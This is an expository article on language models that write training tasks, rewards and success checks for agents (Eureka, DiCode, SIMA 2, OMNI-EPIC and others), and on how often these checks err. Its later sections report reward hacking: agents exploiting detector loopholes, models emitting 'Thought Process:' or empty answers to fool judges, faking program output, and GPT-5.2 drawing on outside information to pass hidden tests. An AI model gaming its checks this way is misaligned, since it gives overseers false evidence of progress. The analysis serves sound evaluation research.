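For the final test, Liang and colleagues designed 20 types of obstacle course, each at ten difficulties, and did not show them to GPT-4o. Across three random seeds, the final Eurekaverse policy reached on average nearly two more of the eight goals than a policy trained on the human-designed courses from the earlier parkour project. The policy trained on human-designed courses learned faster at first but then stopped improving, probably because it had few distinct courses to learn from. The Eurekaverse policy performed nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the test courses. Training on randomly placed boxes and ramps brought no improvement.

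Some ablations test whether Eurekaverse needs feedback from training. When the prompt always asked for harder courses and gave no training results, the policy improved at a similar rate in the early rounds and then got worse. Others trained the policy on a fixed set of courses, which came from the first round, came from the last round, or were written by GPT-4o to be as varied as possible. All three did worse than the full system, so a large and varied set of courses was not enough by itself.

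These comparisons have two minor confounds. The full system trains eight policies and builds on the best ones, while the ablations with fixed courses appear to train only one, so selection among policies may explain some of the gap. The researchers also had access to the test courses, though GPT-4o did not, and they dropped one component of an earlier version after finding that better difficulty settings gave higher test results without it. They applied the same settings to every method, though, so this tuning doesn't obviously explain the advantage over human-designed courses.

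The trials on a physical robot are stronger evidence. A real robot can't read exact terrain heights from a simulator, so the researchers trained a second policy to imitate the first using a depth camera. With this second policy, the robot jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres, climbed boxes more than 50 centimetres high, walked up a 30-degree ramp and completed a staircase. It generally succeeded more often than with the policy trained on human-designed courses. The researchers ran ten trials at each difficulty for the boxes, gaps and ramps. The other policy often tripped the motors' power protection, and it damaged the robot on the ramp, so the researchers abandoned its remaining ramp trials.

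The researchers also built four mixed courses after training. One included a yoga ball, and in another people threw objects at the robot and widened a gap as it approached. The robot completed all four, although the researchers give no success rate. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit badly built courses in simulation, it would probably have failed on real boxes and gaps.

Eurekaverse can therefore vary the terrain almost without limit, but every task is still about crossing it. It could not produce OMNI-EPIC's task of pushing a cube into a zone, because there are no movable objects and the success count depends only on the robot's position. But people have only one reward and one success count to validate, and only the terrain and the eight goal positions need checking for each new course.

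### Eureka: the model writes the reward

Eureka reverses this arrangement. People supply the simulated world, the task description and a *fitness measure*, a function that scores a trained policy. The model writes the reward used in training. If $M$ is the world, $R$ a reward function and $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ the policy that results from training on $R$ in $M$, the aim is to find

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

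where $F$ is the fitness measure. On many of the tasks $F$ is a plain yes or no, which is hard to train on directly, so Eureka uses the model to write the shaped reward that people would otherwise have to design by trial and error.

GPT-4 reads the task description and the code of the environment, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one that runs and scores the policies with $F$. It then gives GPT-4 the best reward function and a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. With five rounds and five restarts, Eureka can try up to 400 reward functions for one task. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, without this summary, the average normalised result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

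They tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, including two-handed tasks such as passing an object from one hand to the other. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because the detailed results show Eureka matching or beating the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks (all 9 in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other).

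Ma and colleagues also used the fitness measure both to select the best of several hundred reward functions and to report the results. They trained five new policies on each final reward, which reduces the effect of one lucky run. The human rewards did not go through a comparable search in the experiment, although they had the advantage of training settings that suited them. So the results show that Eureka is good at finding rewards that raise a given score, but not whether the behaviour was better in ways the score doesn't measure.

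One of the printed examples shows what a reliable fitness measure can make up for. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand towards a target orientation. GPT-4's revised reward includes a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and above a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is

$$0.2\, e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of rotation. The minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as the object spins faster. It is largest just above the threshold and has lost more than 99% of its value by the time $\omega$ reaches 1.5. A person reading the code would probably call this a mistake. Eureka can keep the reward anyway if the trained policy scores well, and if the mistake causes bad results, another candidate should win.

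That protection depends on $F$, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness measure may not fully match what people want. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and gave feedback in words instead of relying on the score. Twenty other people then compared videos of the result with videos of a humanoid trained with the original best reward. A large majority preferred the version trained with human feedback, which ran slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

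Eureka is the easiest of these systems to audit, because people who trust the fitness measure don't have to inspect the hundreds of reward functions it selects from. But Eureka doesn't produce new tasks, so people have to build a world and write a fitness measure for each task.

### DiCode: the model picks goals from a list

In DiCode, the open-weights model Qwen3-235B invents tasks but does not write the success check. It writes code for each level, which can place blocks, creatures and resources, give the agent equipment, and change settings such as how much damage enemies do. The goal is one or more of Craftax's 67 achievements, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie, and a human-written function checks whether the game has recorded every achievement in the goal.

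This removes most of the need to translate words into measurements, because the game already defines what it means to collect coal. However, a level's goal can only be something the game records. Craftax has no achievement for building a shelter, for example, so DiCode could put an agent in a dangerous landscape but couldn't set shelter-building as the goal.

A level can still be wrong in a few places. The model has to list the achievements the agent must earn separately from those the starting world already covers. For example, an agent that starts with a wooden pickaxe shouldn't have to make one. If the model puts this achievement in the wrong list, the agent might have to do something pointless or get credit for something it never did. The prompt marks this distinction as a critical rule. An auditor would also check that no generated program replaces the shared success function with its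 own version, which Python normally allows.

Unlike OMNI-EPIC's tasks, these levels are useful only if they lead towards the full game, so it matters which earlier level the model builds on. DiCode looks for a level that the agent completes at least half the time but whose existing variations the agent completes less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours levels with a high *learnability* score, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, so a level decided mostly by luck can keep a high score without teaching anything. Mitsides and colleagues name this as a weakness.

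Their ablations give the best evidence in these papers of how much it helps to let the model write worlds. On unseen worlds, the full system's mean return was 48.55, 17% higher than the strongest competing method's 41.59. When the model could choose goals but not change the world, the return was 42.82, so choosing goals alone brought only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest came from letting the model give the agent better starting equipment, place resources nearby or weaken enemies.

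Feedback was just as important. Without information about the agent's performance or the level to build on, the model's levels gave a return of 41.12, no better than ordinary training. When the system picked the starting levels at random, the average return fell only to 46.44, but the agent almost stopped winning late-game fights. Its success rate against gnome warriors, for instance, dropped from 14.7% to 0.6%.

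The gains were largest for skills that the agent needs before it can go deeper into the game. DiCode's agent made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second underground floor in 32%, compared with 9%. These figures come from eight runs and 1,024 test worlds. All methods had the same number of simulated steps, but on matched hardware DiCode took about 32 hours and ordinary training about 9, partly because DiCode had to compile new code throughout the run. About 40% of the model's programs failed to run, and DiCode discarded them without trying to repair them.

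DiCode's final test is also less independent than Eurekaverse's. The test worlds are new, but they come from Craftax, and the model's prompt includes that game's rules and the agent's results so far. The test suits DiCode's aim of getting better at Craftax, but it provides less evidence about whether the model would generate useful levels for a goal it didn't know in advance.

### SIMA 2: the model sets and scores the tasks

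Eureka, Eurekaverse and DiCode all rely on a simulator whose state code can read, but commercial games usually don't give researchers that access. The SIMA 2 agent plays from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse, as a human would. It is a Gemini model trained first on recordings of people playing and then on tasks with human-written checks, so most of its training doesn't involve generated tasks. The SIMA Team added a self-improvement stage to see whether the agent could keep learning in an unfamiliar game without more human demonstrations.

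In that stage, one Gemini model looks at the current situation and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out. Another scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The agent then trains on the scored attempts. The researchers adjusted the rubric's wording until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

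The same score therefore serves as both the reward and the success verdict. A detector that reads the game's state could report that a campfire is out, while Gemini has to determine this from the picture. If the verdict is wrong, it is still used in training, and there is no separate success function that might reveal the error.

The first experiment used the Viking survival game ASKA and a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At the start, the agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of self-improvement, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than experienced human players'. But this comparison used the same Gemini-based scoring that the agent had trained on, so the agent had many chances to learn what raises the score, while the people were just playing the game. The result is good evidence that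 the agent became better at satisfying the scorer, but weaker evidence that it became better than people at the tasks.

The second ASKA experiment is more convincing. Gemini chose the tasks, concentrating on skills where the agent's scores were low. The researchers then gave the agent instructions for the steps needed to progress in the game. The agent got much further than the version without self-improvement and built a shelter within an hour. Players can build a shelter only after gathering and crafting the right things, so a generous scorer alone could not have produced this result. But people supplied the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent could have planned the same progress on its own.

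A third experiment replaced the game with Genie 3, a neural network that generates an interactive world from a text description or an image. The agent trained on tasks in urban scenes, mostly finding its way to an object, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural scenes, which it had not trained on. Genie 3 has no underlying game engine, so nobody could write a success function that looks up an object's position, and a detector has to rely on video alone.

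Using models in this way allows the widest range of worlds, because it needs only a screen and an instruction. It also changes what people have to check. In OMNI-EPIC, they have to check each new success function, but a bad one mainly affects its own task and those built on it. SIMA 2 uses one scorer for every task, so people can measure its accuracy by comparing a sample of its verdicts with their own. But if the scorer regularly mistakes a smouldering campfire for one that is out, it will make that mistake in every task with a campfire, and a sample of mostly berry-picking and menu tasks could miss it.

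## Measuring how often a success detector is right

The campfire problem applies to code as well as video, because a sample reveals a detector's mistake only if it includes attempts where the mistake changes the verdict. The faulty cube function, which measures the robot's distance from the target zone instead of the cube's, would look perfect if every recorded attempt ended with the robot stuck far from the zone.

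### Collecting attempts and labelling them

To validate a detector, people need attempts that include clear successes, clear failures and near misses. Recording the agent at several stages of training helps, because an untrained robot rarely gets close enough to success to make the verdict uncertain. People can also produce attempts themselves, for example with the game interface that Faldor and colleagues built, which lets a player drive the R2D2 robot through generated tasks with a keyboard. They present it as entertainment, but an auditor could use it to park the robot in the zone, leave the cube outside, and see what `get_success` returns.

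Next, people label each attempt from the task description and a recording, without seeing the detector's code or verdict. Several labels per attempt are better than one. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) used a majority vote where raters disagreed, and also had raters mark the moment of success. That moment matters when the agent can undo its success, for example when a robot inserts a gear and then pulls it out.

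The number of attempts limits what a clean result can prove. If a detector wrongly accepts a share $p$ of failed attempts, the chance that it makes no such error in $n$ independent failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a success detector marks none of 30 failed attempts as successes, its false-success rate could still be nearly 10%. A few hundred labelled attempts can measure SIMA 2's single scorer fairly well, but OMNI-EPIC has a separate function for each task, so establishing even that 10% limit would take 30 failed attempts per task.

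### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The table shows two invented detectors, each tested on the same 100 attempts. The agent really succeeded in 20 of them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Real successes rejected (false failures) | 0 | 10 |
| Failed attempts accepted (false successes) | 10 | 0 |
| Failed attempts rejected | 70 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
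| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 75% |
| Share of "yes" verdicts that are right | 67% | 100% |

Both detectors are right 90 times out of 100. But if each attempt were the final result on a different task, A would fill a third of the archive's learned list with tasks that no agent had learned, while B would put ten learned tasks on the failed list. The last row of the table is then the *archive precision*, the share of tasks marked learned that were really learned:

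$$\text{archive precision} = \frac{\text{real successes accepted}}{\text{real successes accepted} + \text{false successes}}$$

Researchers often report *balanced accuracy* instead, which is the average of the share of real successes accepted and the share of failed attempts rejected. Du and colleagues used it because their test sets could contain many more outcomes of one kind than the other. A detector that always returns "no" would have 80% ordinary accuracy on these attempts but only 50% balanced accuracy, no better than guessing. But balanced accuracy is much higher for A than for B, although only B keeps false successes out of the archive.

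Which detector is better depends on its use. Detector B misses half of the agent's real successes, so a system trained on its outputs would learn slowly. If a paper reports the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, readers can decide which detector suits them and work out its precision for an agent that succeeds more or less often than the one tested.

### What the 72.7% in OMNI-EPIC leaves open

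Faldor and colleagues recruited 50 people through an online platform and showed them task descriptions and videos of the robot attempting the tasks. The participants' judgements agreed with the success functions 72.7% of the time. Each response took less than a minute and paid $0.25.

The paper doesn't break the 72.7% down by task or by type of error, so the archive could contain many false successes or none. Suppose the study covered the 22 tasks that agents attempted in the main run, with one final human judgement for each. The detector marked 16 of them as learned and 6 as failed. Agreement with the human judgements on 16 of the 22 tasks would give 72.7% and leave six wrong verdicts.

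| Where the six wrong verdicts fall | Really learned, of the 16 marked learned | Archive precision |
|---|---|---|
| All among the learned tasks | 10 | 62.5% |
| Three among the learned, three among the failed | 13 | 81% |
| All among the failed tasks | 16 | 100% |

The match between 16 of 22 and the published percentage may be a coincidence, since 8 of 11 or 24 of 33 would give the same figure, and the study could have counted individual responses instead of tasks. If the illustration is right, the top of the range is hard to believe, because agents would have to have completed every task on the failed list, including pushing a box to a target on a moving platform. But the published figure doesn't rule out either the top of the range or 62.5%.

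Some of the 27.3% disagreement may be human error. A generated description can include a dozen conditions about distances, time limits and penalties, and a participant with less than a minute may miss one. Some conditions are also hard to see in a video, such as whether the robot touched a wall or stopped just short of it, though the code can check this in the simulator. An expert could tell human errors from detector errors by inspecting the disputed videos alongside the simulator's record, which would probably take an afternoon for 22 tasks.

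### Model-written code on familiar tasks

*SEES* (2026) tested code of this kind with more attempts and a stricter reference. Its system improves robot policies in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen with 65 single-step tasks and 300 longer ones. The system finds the step where a robot fails most often, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes a success function for that step. The prompt contains the instruction, the identifiers of the relevant objects, and documentation for the simulator functions that report where things are and what touches what.

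RoboCasa365 already has an official success function for each task, so the researchers could run that function and the success detector on the same recordings. They used 18 single-step tasks with 50 attempts at each, 900 in total. The two programs agreed on 97.8% of frames and gave the same final verdict in 95.9% of attempts. On 13 of the 18 tasks, they gave the same verdict every time.

*SEES* doesn't list false successes and false failures separately, but both rates can be estimated from its other figures. GPT-5.6 Sol's functions recognised 96.4% of the frames that the official functions counted as successful, and their balanced accuracy was 98.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of that 96.4% and the share of unsuccessful frames correctly rejected, so the second share must be close to 100%. The generated functions were apparently a little too strict and hardly ever too lenient, which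 is the safer kind of error for an archive.

The errors were also concentrated in a few tasks. The functions disagreed with the official ones on 4.1% of 900 attempts, or about 37, all within five tasks that had 250 attempts between them. Roughly one verdict in seven on those five tasks was wrong by the official standard. A builder who saw only the overall 95.9% agreement might not realise that more than a quarter of the functions disagreed with the official ones at least once.

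These numbers are much better than OMNI-EPIC's, surely in part because GPT-5.6 Sol is two years newer than Claude 3 Opus. But the job was also easier. To check a grasp, the model could call a simulator function that reports whether the robot is holding an object, whereas OMNI-EPIC's model often has to build such a test from positions and contacts. The kitchen and its objects already worked, so the model couldn't make a task impossible by building the world badly. The tasks were short and ordinary. Unlike newly invented tasks about moving bridges or construction debris, they also came from a published benchmark with official functions, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen those functions, or similar ones, during training.

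The two studies also compared success detectors with different references. *SEES* used the benchmark's official functions, so it shows how well GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the benchmark's definition of success. If an official function has a fault and the model repeats it, the two programs will still agree. The OMNI-EPIC study used people's judgments of what they saw, which are noisier but can reveal a definition that makes no sense to a human.

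Neither kind of comparison is a good test for gaming unless the attempts come from an agent that had a reason to game the detector. The 900 attempts came from a robot policy that had learned from human demonstrations and had never trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's functions. Its failures were presumably ordinary ones, such as dropping an object or missing a handle. An agent trained to make a function return "yes" searches for any state that does so, including states that no genuine attempt at the task would reach. This matters for *SEES*, where the same function supplies the training reward. A direct test would run both programs again on attempts recorded after training.

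After three rounds of training on generated functions, one of the robot policies improved from 47.2% to 55.7% on the single-step tasks under the benchmark's own evaluation. This offers some indirect reassurance, because the robot must have learned something besides how to satisfy GPT-5.6 Sol's code. However, the gain doesn't measure how many of the "yes" verdicts during training were false.

### Judging success from images

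Open simulators, like physical robots and closed commercial games, can need a visual judge, because success in some tasks depends on how something looks. Faldor and colleagues give the examples of building a castle and arranging boxes to resemble an elephant. A function could measure the position of every box, but someone would first have to specify which positions make the boxes resemble an elephant.

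In their own experiment with a visual judge, they gave the model one snapshot per second, the task description and the environment code. They instructed it to count a task as failed if the environment made success impossible, and to answer "no" when unsure. Such a judge could notice a broken environment, which `get_success` is not meant to do. They rejected the idea in 2024 because of preliminary tests, for which they give no error rates, but they expected the models to improve quickly.

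Du and colleagues had already turned success detection into a question about a short video, such as whether the agent placed the cactus to the left of the sofa. They trained Flamingo, an early vision-language model, on human labels for videos from a simulated household, a real robot and people filming from their own point of view. It did better than purpose-built detectors in the simulated household and on the real robot when the wording of tasks or the camera view changed. Unseen videos of people in everyday life remained hard to judge.

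They also had to turn verdicts on short clips into a verdict on a whole attempt. For household tasks, they counted an attempt as successful if the model answered "yes" on any clip. This makes sense for an action that happens once, but it gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly accepts a clip with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $m$ clips is

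$$1-(1-q)^m$$

With a 2% error rate per clip, an attempt of ten clips has an 18% chance of passing by mistake if the errors are independent. Errors on neighbouring clips probably aren't, so the real chance may be lower.

A similar effect may have contributed to a poor result in *SEES*. *SEES* used Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weights vision-language model, to judge after every short run of actions whether the robot had finished its current step. Over 243 attempts at individual steps, the model's rate of false successes was 17.7%, compared with 3.3% for a small detector attached to the robot's own policy and trained on demonstrations with marked completion times. The paper doesn't draw a general conclusion about visual judges, because only the small detector was trained on the right kind of examples and the attempts covered only two long tasks.

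The most recent results are better, at least on data similar to the training data. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open-weights vision-language model on 52,598 records to judge videos of robot arms and similar machines. The model receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, and returns a probability of success. The table gives balanced accuracy for RoboJev, its base model and three commercial models.

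| Judge | Frames from main camera | Familiar robot, 268 attempts | Two withheld tasks, 80 attempts | Unseen labs and robots, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| Its starting model | 10 | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |

The middle column is a subset of the one before it. RoboJev's special training helped with a robot and laboratory it knew, but in unfamiliar settings it scored slightly below its starting model. None of the judges Chen tested reached 80% in the unfamiliar settings. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all but one of the 459 attempts, so missing answers don't explain its score. An open-ended system that keeps inventing new worlds works under conditions closer to those in the last column than the first.

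Here too, balanced accuracy does not show which type of error RoboJev made. The first set contained 111 successes and 157 failures. A score of 95.2% could mean that RoboJev accepted every success and about 15 of the failures, so that 88% of its "yes" verdicts were right, or that it accepted no failures and all of its "yes" verdicts were right. By the same calculation, anywhere from about 75% to 100% of its "yes" verdicts on the unfamiliar robots could be right. Chen found that RoboJev's probabilities on those robots were often too low, which suggests that it rejected many real successes. The released data include every prediction, so anyone can count the errors exactly.

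The higher scores look somewhat better than they should, for several reasons. Chen looked at the test sets while developing the model. In a further test on 200 videos from the robotics community, RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the 135 that the only human labeller could judge. The labeller could not tell whether the robot had succeeded in the other 65, but a training loop would need verdicts on videos like those too. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied some of the training labels, so RoboJev may have learned mistakes that they share. Chen has not yet measured what happens when a robot trains on RoboJev's verdicts, and warns that a controller could exploit errors in the reward.

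For a task such as pushing a cube into a zone in a simulator, a carefully written function is still the better main detector. A visual judge is necessary for the elephant and for most physical robots. It could also serve as a second opinion on code, which may measure from the wrong variable, an error the judge is unlikely to make. A bad camera angle can mislead the judge but is unlikely to affect the code.

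### How often human-written tests are wrong

It is fairer to compare model-written detectors with the human-written tests that software engineering benchmarks use to decide success than with an imaginary perfect test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real bug reports. A model is given the report and the existing code but not the tests, and it passes if its changed code passes all of them. Three experts checked each problem before it entered the benchmark.

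The tests still had many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so the test would crash on a valid fix that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

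These faults produce false failures. The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark, and the share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems have similar faults. The audit was unlikely to find many false successes, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, and a test that accepts bad solutions tends to produce passes.

The same audit found that passing a faulty test can be a warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning included information from release notes about a parameter that the hidden test required.

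A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both kinds of error in the 731 public problems of SWE-bench Pro, which was meant to be the better replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per problem, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

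Most of these problems had overly strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions, or requirements that the description left out. A smaller group had *low-coverage* tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass, producing a false success. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, while low coverage was the human reviewers' most common label for 9.4%. The two reviews differed more on this label than on any other, which suggests that lenient tests are harder to spot than strict ones. People usually have a reason to investigate when a strict test rejects good work, but bad work that passes a lenient test looks like progress. The reviewers examined only the flagged problems, so the true share of lenient tests may be higher.

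A faulty test can still give the right verdict on most attempts, so the audits' counts of broken tests are hard to compare directly with OMNI-EPIC's 72.7%. In *SEES*, five of 18 generated functions disagreed with the official ones at least once, but only about 4% of verdicts differed. The best frontier model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the problems, so if 30% of them are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

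The audits show that expert review before release doesn't guarantee good tests, even when the people writing them understand the task and have a working solution. OMNI-EPIC's model writes its tests with neither a working solution nor a reviewer. The audits also suggest that an auditor of a task archive should spend most of their effort watching recordings of tasks that the detector marked as learned, because investigating only the tasks marked as failed would repeat the bias of the first audit.

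## What training does to a flawed reward or success function

The audits counted errors in fixed sets of tests and recordings. Training an agent on a detector's verdicts, however, changes the attempts that the detector has to judge. The damage then depends more on whether the agent can learn to cause errors than on how many errors the detector makes.

### Errors that the agent cannot influence

Suppose the verdict itself is the reward, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The detector accepts real successes at rate $s$ and failed attempts at rate $f$, and neither rate depends on what the agent does. If the agent really succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, its chance of a yes is

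$$P(\text{yes}) = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

The first term, $f$, is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy scores higher. The second grows with $p$ as long as $s$ is larger than $f$. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, an agent that improves from 20% to 30% real success raises its average reward from 0.27 to 0.355. This gain of 0.085 is 85% of the 0.10 that a perfect detector would give, so the learning signal is weaker but still rewards real improvement.

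Most research on this question concerns language models, which now often train on maths and programming problems with an automatic check as the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived the same relationship for such checks. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory of training around $s-f$. In their theory, training eliminates wrong answers if $s-f$ is positive and makes them dominate if it is negative, and noise affects only the speed of learning as long as $s-f$ stays positive. Their experiments with a model that writes Python programs also showed learning reverse direction at zero.

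Slower learning can still be a serious problem when successes are rare. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts, this detector accepts 19 of the successes and 98 of the failures, so about five out of six rewarded attempts are failures. The false rewards fall equally on every kind of failure, so they cancel out over enough attempts, but an agent with only an hour to learn a task may run out of time before that happens.

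Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested different kinds of reward error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew every correct answer, so they could corrupt the reward on purpose and still measure the model's true accuracy. The table shows how often two language models answered new questions correctly after training.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
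|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

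Qwen lost at most 3.4 percentage points to random errors, even when the detector accepted half of all wrong answers. OLMo lost up to 13.5 points, so noise may still matter when training time is limited, even if in theory it affects only training speed.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and finds similarly mixed results. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, one model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Another model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, even though $s-f$ was 0.4. The review also reports that false successes do more harm than false failures at the same value of $s-f$.

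If people know the two error rates, they can correct the reward. Cai and colleagues replace the observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

which on average equals the true reward. In the example above, a yes becomes about 1.06 and a no becomes about −0.12. The correction assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on the agent's behaviour, so Cai and colleagues also tested what happens when they do. In one experiment, the detector accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. The value of $s-f$ was at least 0.35 for every format, but uncorrected training still left the model with an average score of 17.6%, below the 20.3% it had before training. Corrected training reached more than 31%. So a rough correction can help even when its assumption is false, but a positive $s-f$ does not guarantee improvement.

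### One behaviour that always passes

Suppose the detector from the first example has a loophole. It always reports success when the robot drives into the target zone without the cube, much like the faulty success function in the second cube task. Before training, the robot does this in 1% of its attempts. In the other 99%, it tries to push the cube and actually succeeds 20% of the time.

A pushing attempt earns an average reward of 0.27, while driving in alone earns 1, so training makes driving in alone more common. Better pushing would narrow the gap but not close it, because the detector rejects 5% of real successes, so even perfect pushing would earn only 0.95 on average. Without those false failures, the two behaviours could eventually earn the same reward, but the robot would probably discover the easier one first. After that, nearly every attempt would earn the full reward, leaving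 the robot little to learn from.

Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection, where a behaviour spreads if it earns more than the average. In the simplest version, the share $x_i$ of behaviour $i$ changes as

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is its average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all behaviours. With a reward gap of 0.73, the odds of driving in alone roughly double with each unit of training time. If pushing doesn't improve, the loophole grows from 1% of attempts to 90% in between nine and ten units.

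| | Before training | When the loophole reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the detector accepts | 28% | 93% |
| Attempts that really succeed | 20% | 2% |
| Failed attempts that the detector accepts | 11% | 93% |

Someone who saw only the detector's verdicts would think that training had gone very well.

The last three rows of Egashira and colleagues' results show the same process in real training. When the detector accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, its false-success rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. The model had learned to give close answers, and exact ones earned no extra reward. A robot could similarly learn to leave the cube near the zone rather than in it if the success function allowed too large a margin.

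Rewarding the keyword "Certainly" did little harm to the model's arithmetic, because the model just put the word at the start of mostly correct reasoning. When "python" was the rewarded keyword, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up its output, which led to wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the model produces the trigger before training and by the *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse than average the responses containing the trigger really are. A common trigger that goes with bad answers tends to cause a collapse, while one that goes with good answers tends to stop progress early. A rare trigger that goes with bad answers usually fades.

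An agent also cannot exploit a loophole it never finds. One model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the reward for that word had no effect on it. The models also did not exploit the loophole when the detector rewarded the word only half the time, which suggests that an unreliable loophole can be much less dangerous than a reliable one.

False failures did less harm in these experiments because the model could learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues tried a detector that rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the program identifying the language to make mistakes. The model cannot learn to avoid false failures when the detector rejects every possible success, as it would if the cube were too heavy to move.

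### How often real detectors have such loopholes

Egashira and colleagues added the loopholes deliberately, but Gupta and Joshi describe some that arose naturally. In one case, a language-model judge tended to accept responses that began like careful reasoning. After training, 94% of responses consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted.

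Other faulty detectors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that accept some wrong programs. The share of false successes did not grow during training in any of three sets of runs, so the models did not learn to seek out the bad tests. Some tests were still worse than the average suggests. Close to half of the reward given because of gaps in the tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a check could have identified in advance.

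Each of those tests probably had its own weakness, so a trick that worked on one problem would have been useless on the next. In OMNI-EPIC, by contrast, each agent trains on a single task with a single reward function, so it has much more opportunity to find and perfect a trick that works only on that task.

Model-written tests also tend to reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which language models wrote additional tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective because they rejected a known correct solution. A system that asks its model to be stricter may therefore replace false successes with false failures.

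This evidence comes mainly from language models doing maths. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. *SEES* trained robots on model-written success functions but did not recheck those functions afterwards. How often robots game reward code written by a language model is still unknown.

### Why accuracy before training does not limit errors afterwards

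A detector's false-success rate is an average over the failures that the agent currently produces. If $d_t(b)$ is the share of failures at time $t$ that are of kind $b$, and $a(b)$ is how often the detector accepts that kind, then

$$f_t = \sum_b d_t(b)\,a(b)$$

Training can change $f_t$ without changing the detector, because it changes $d_t$. In the cube example, driving in alone made up about 1% of failures before training and 92% afterwards. A larger sample of early attempts would measure the starting rate more precisely, but it would not bound the later rate. Bounding the later rate would require knowing how the detector classifies every kind of failure the agent might learn.

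Training can give a worse result even when the detector starts with a lower error rate. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the detector accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When they narrowed the range to accept errors on only one side, the detector made fewer mistakes at the start, but training on it gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

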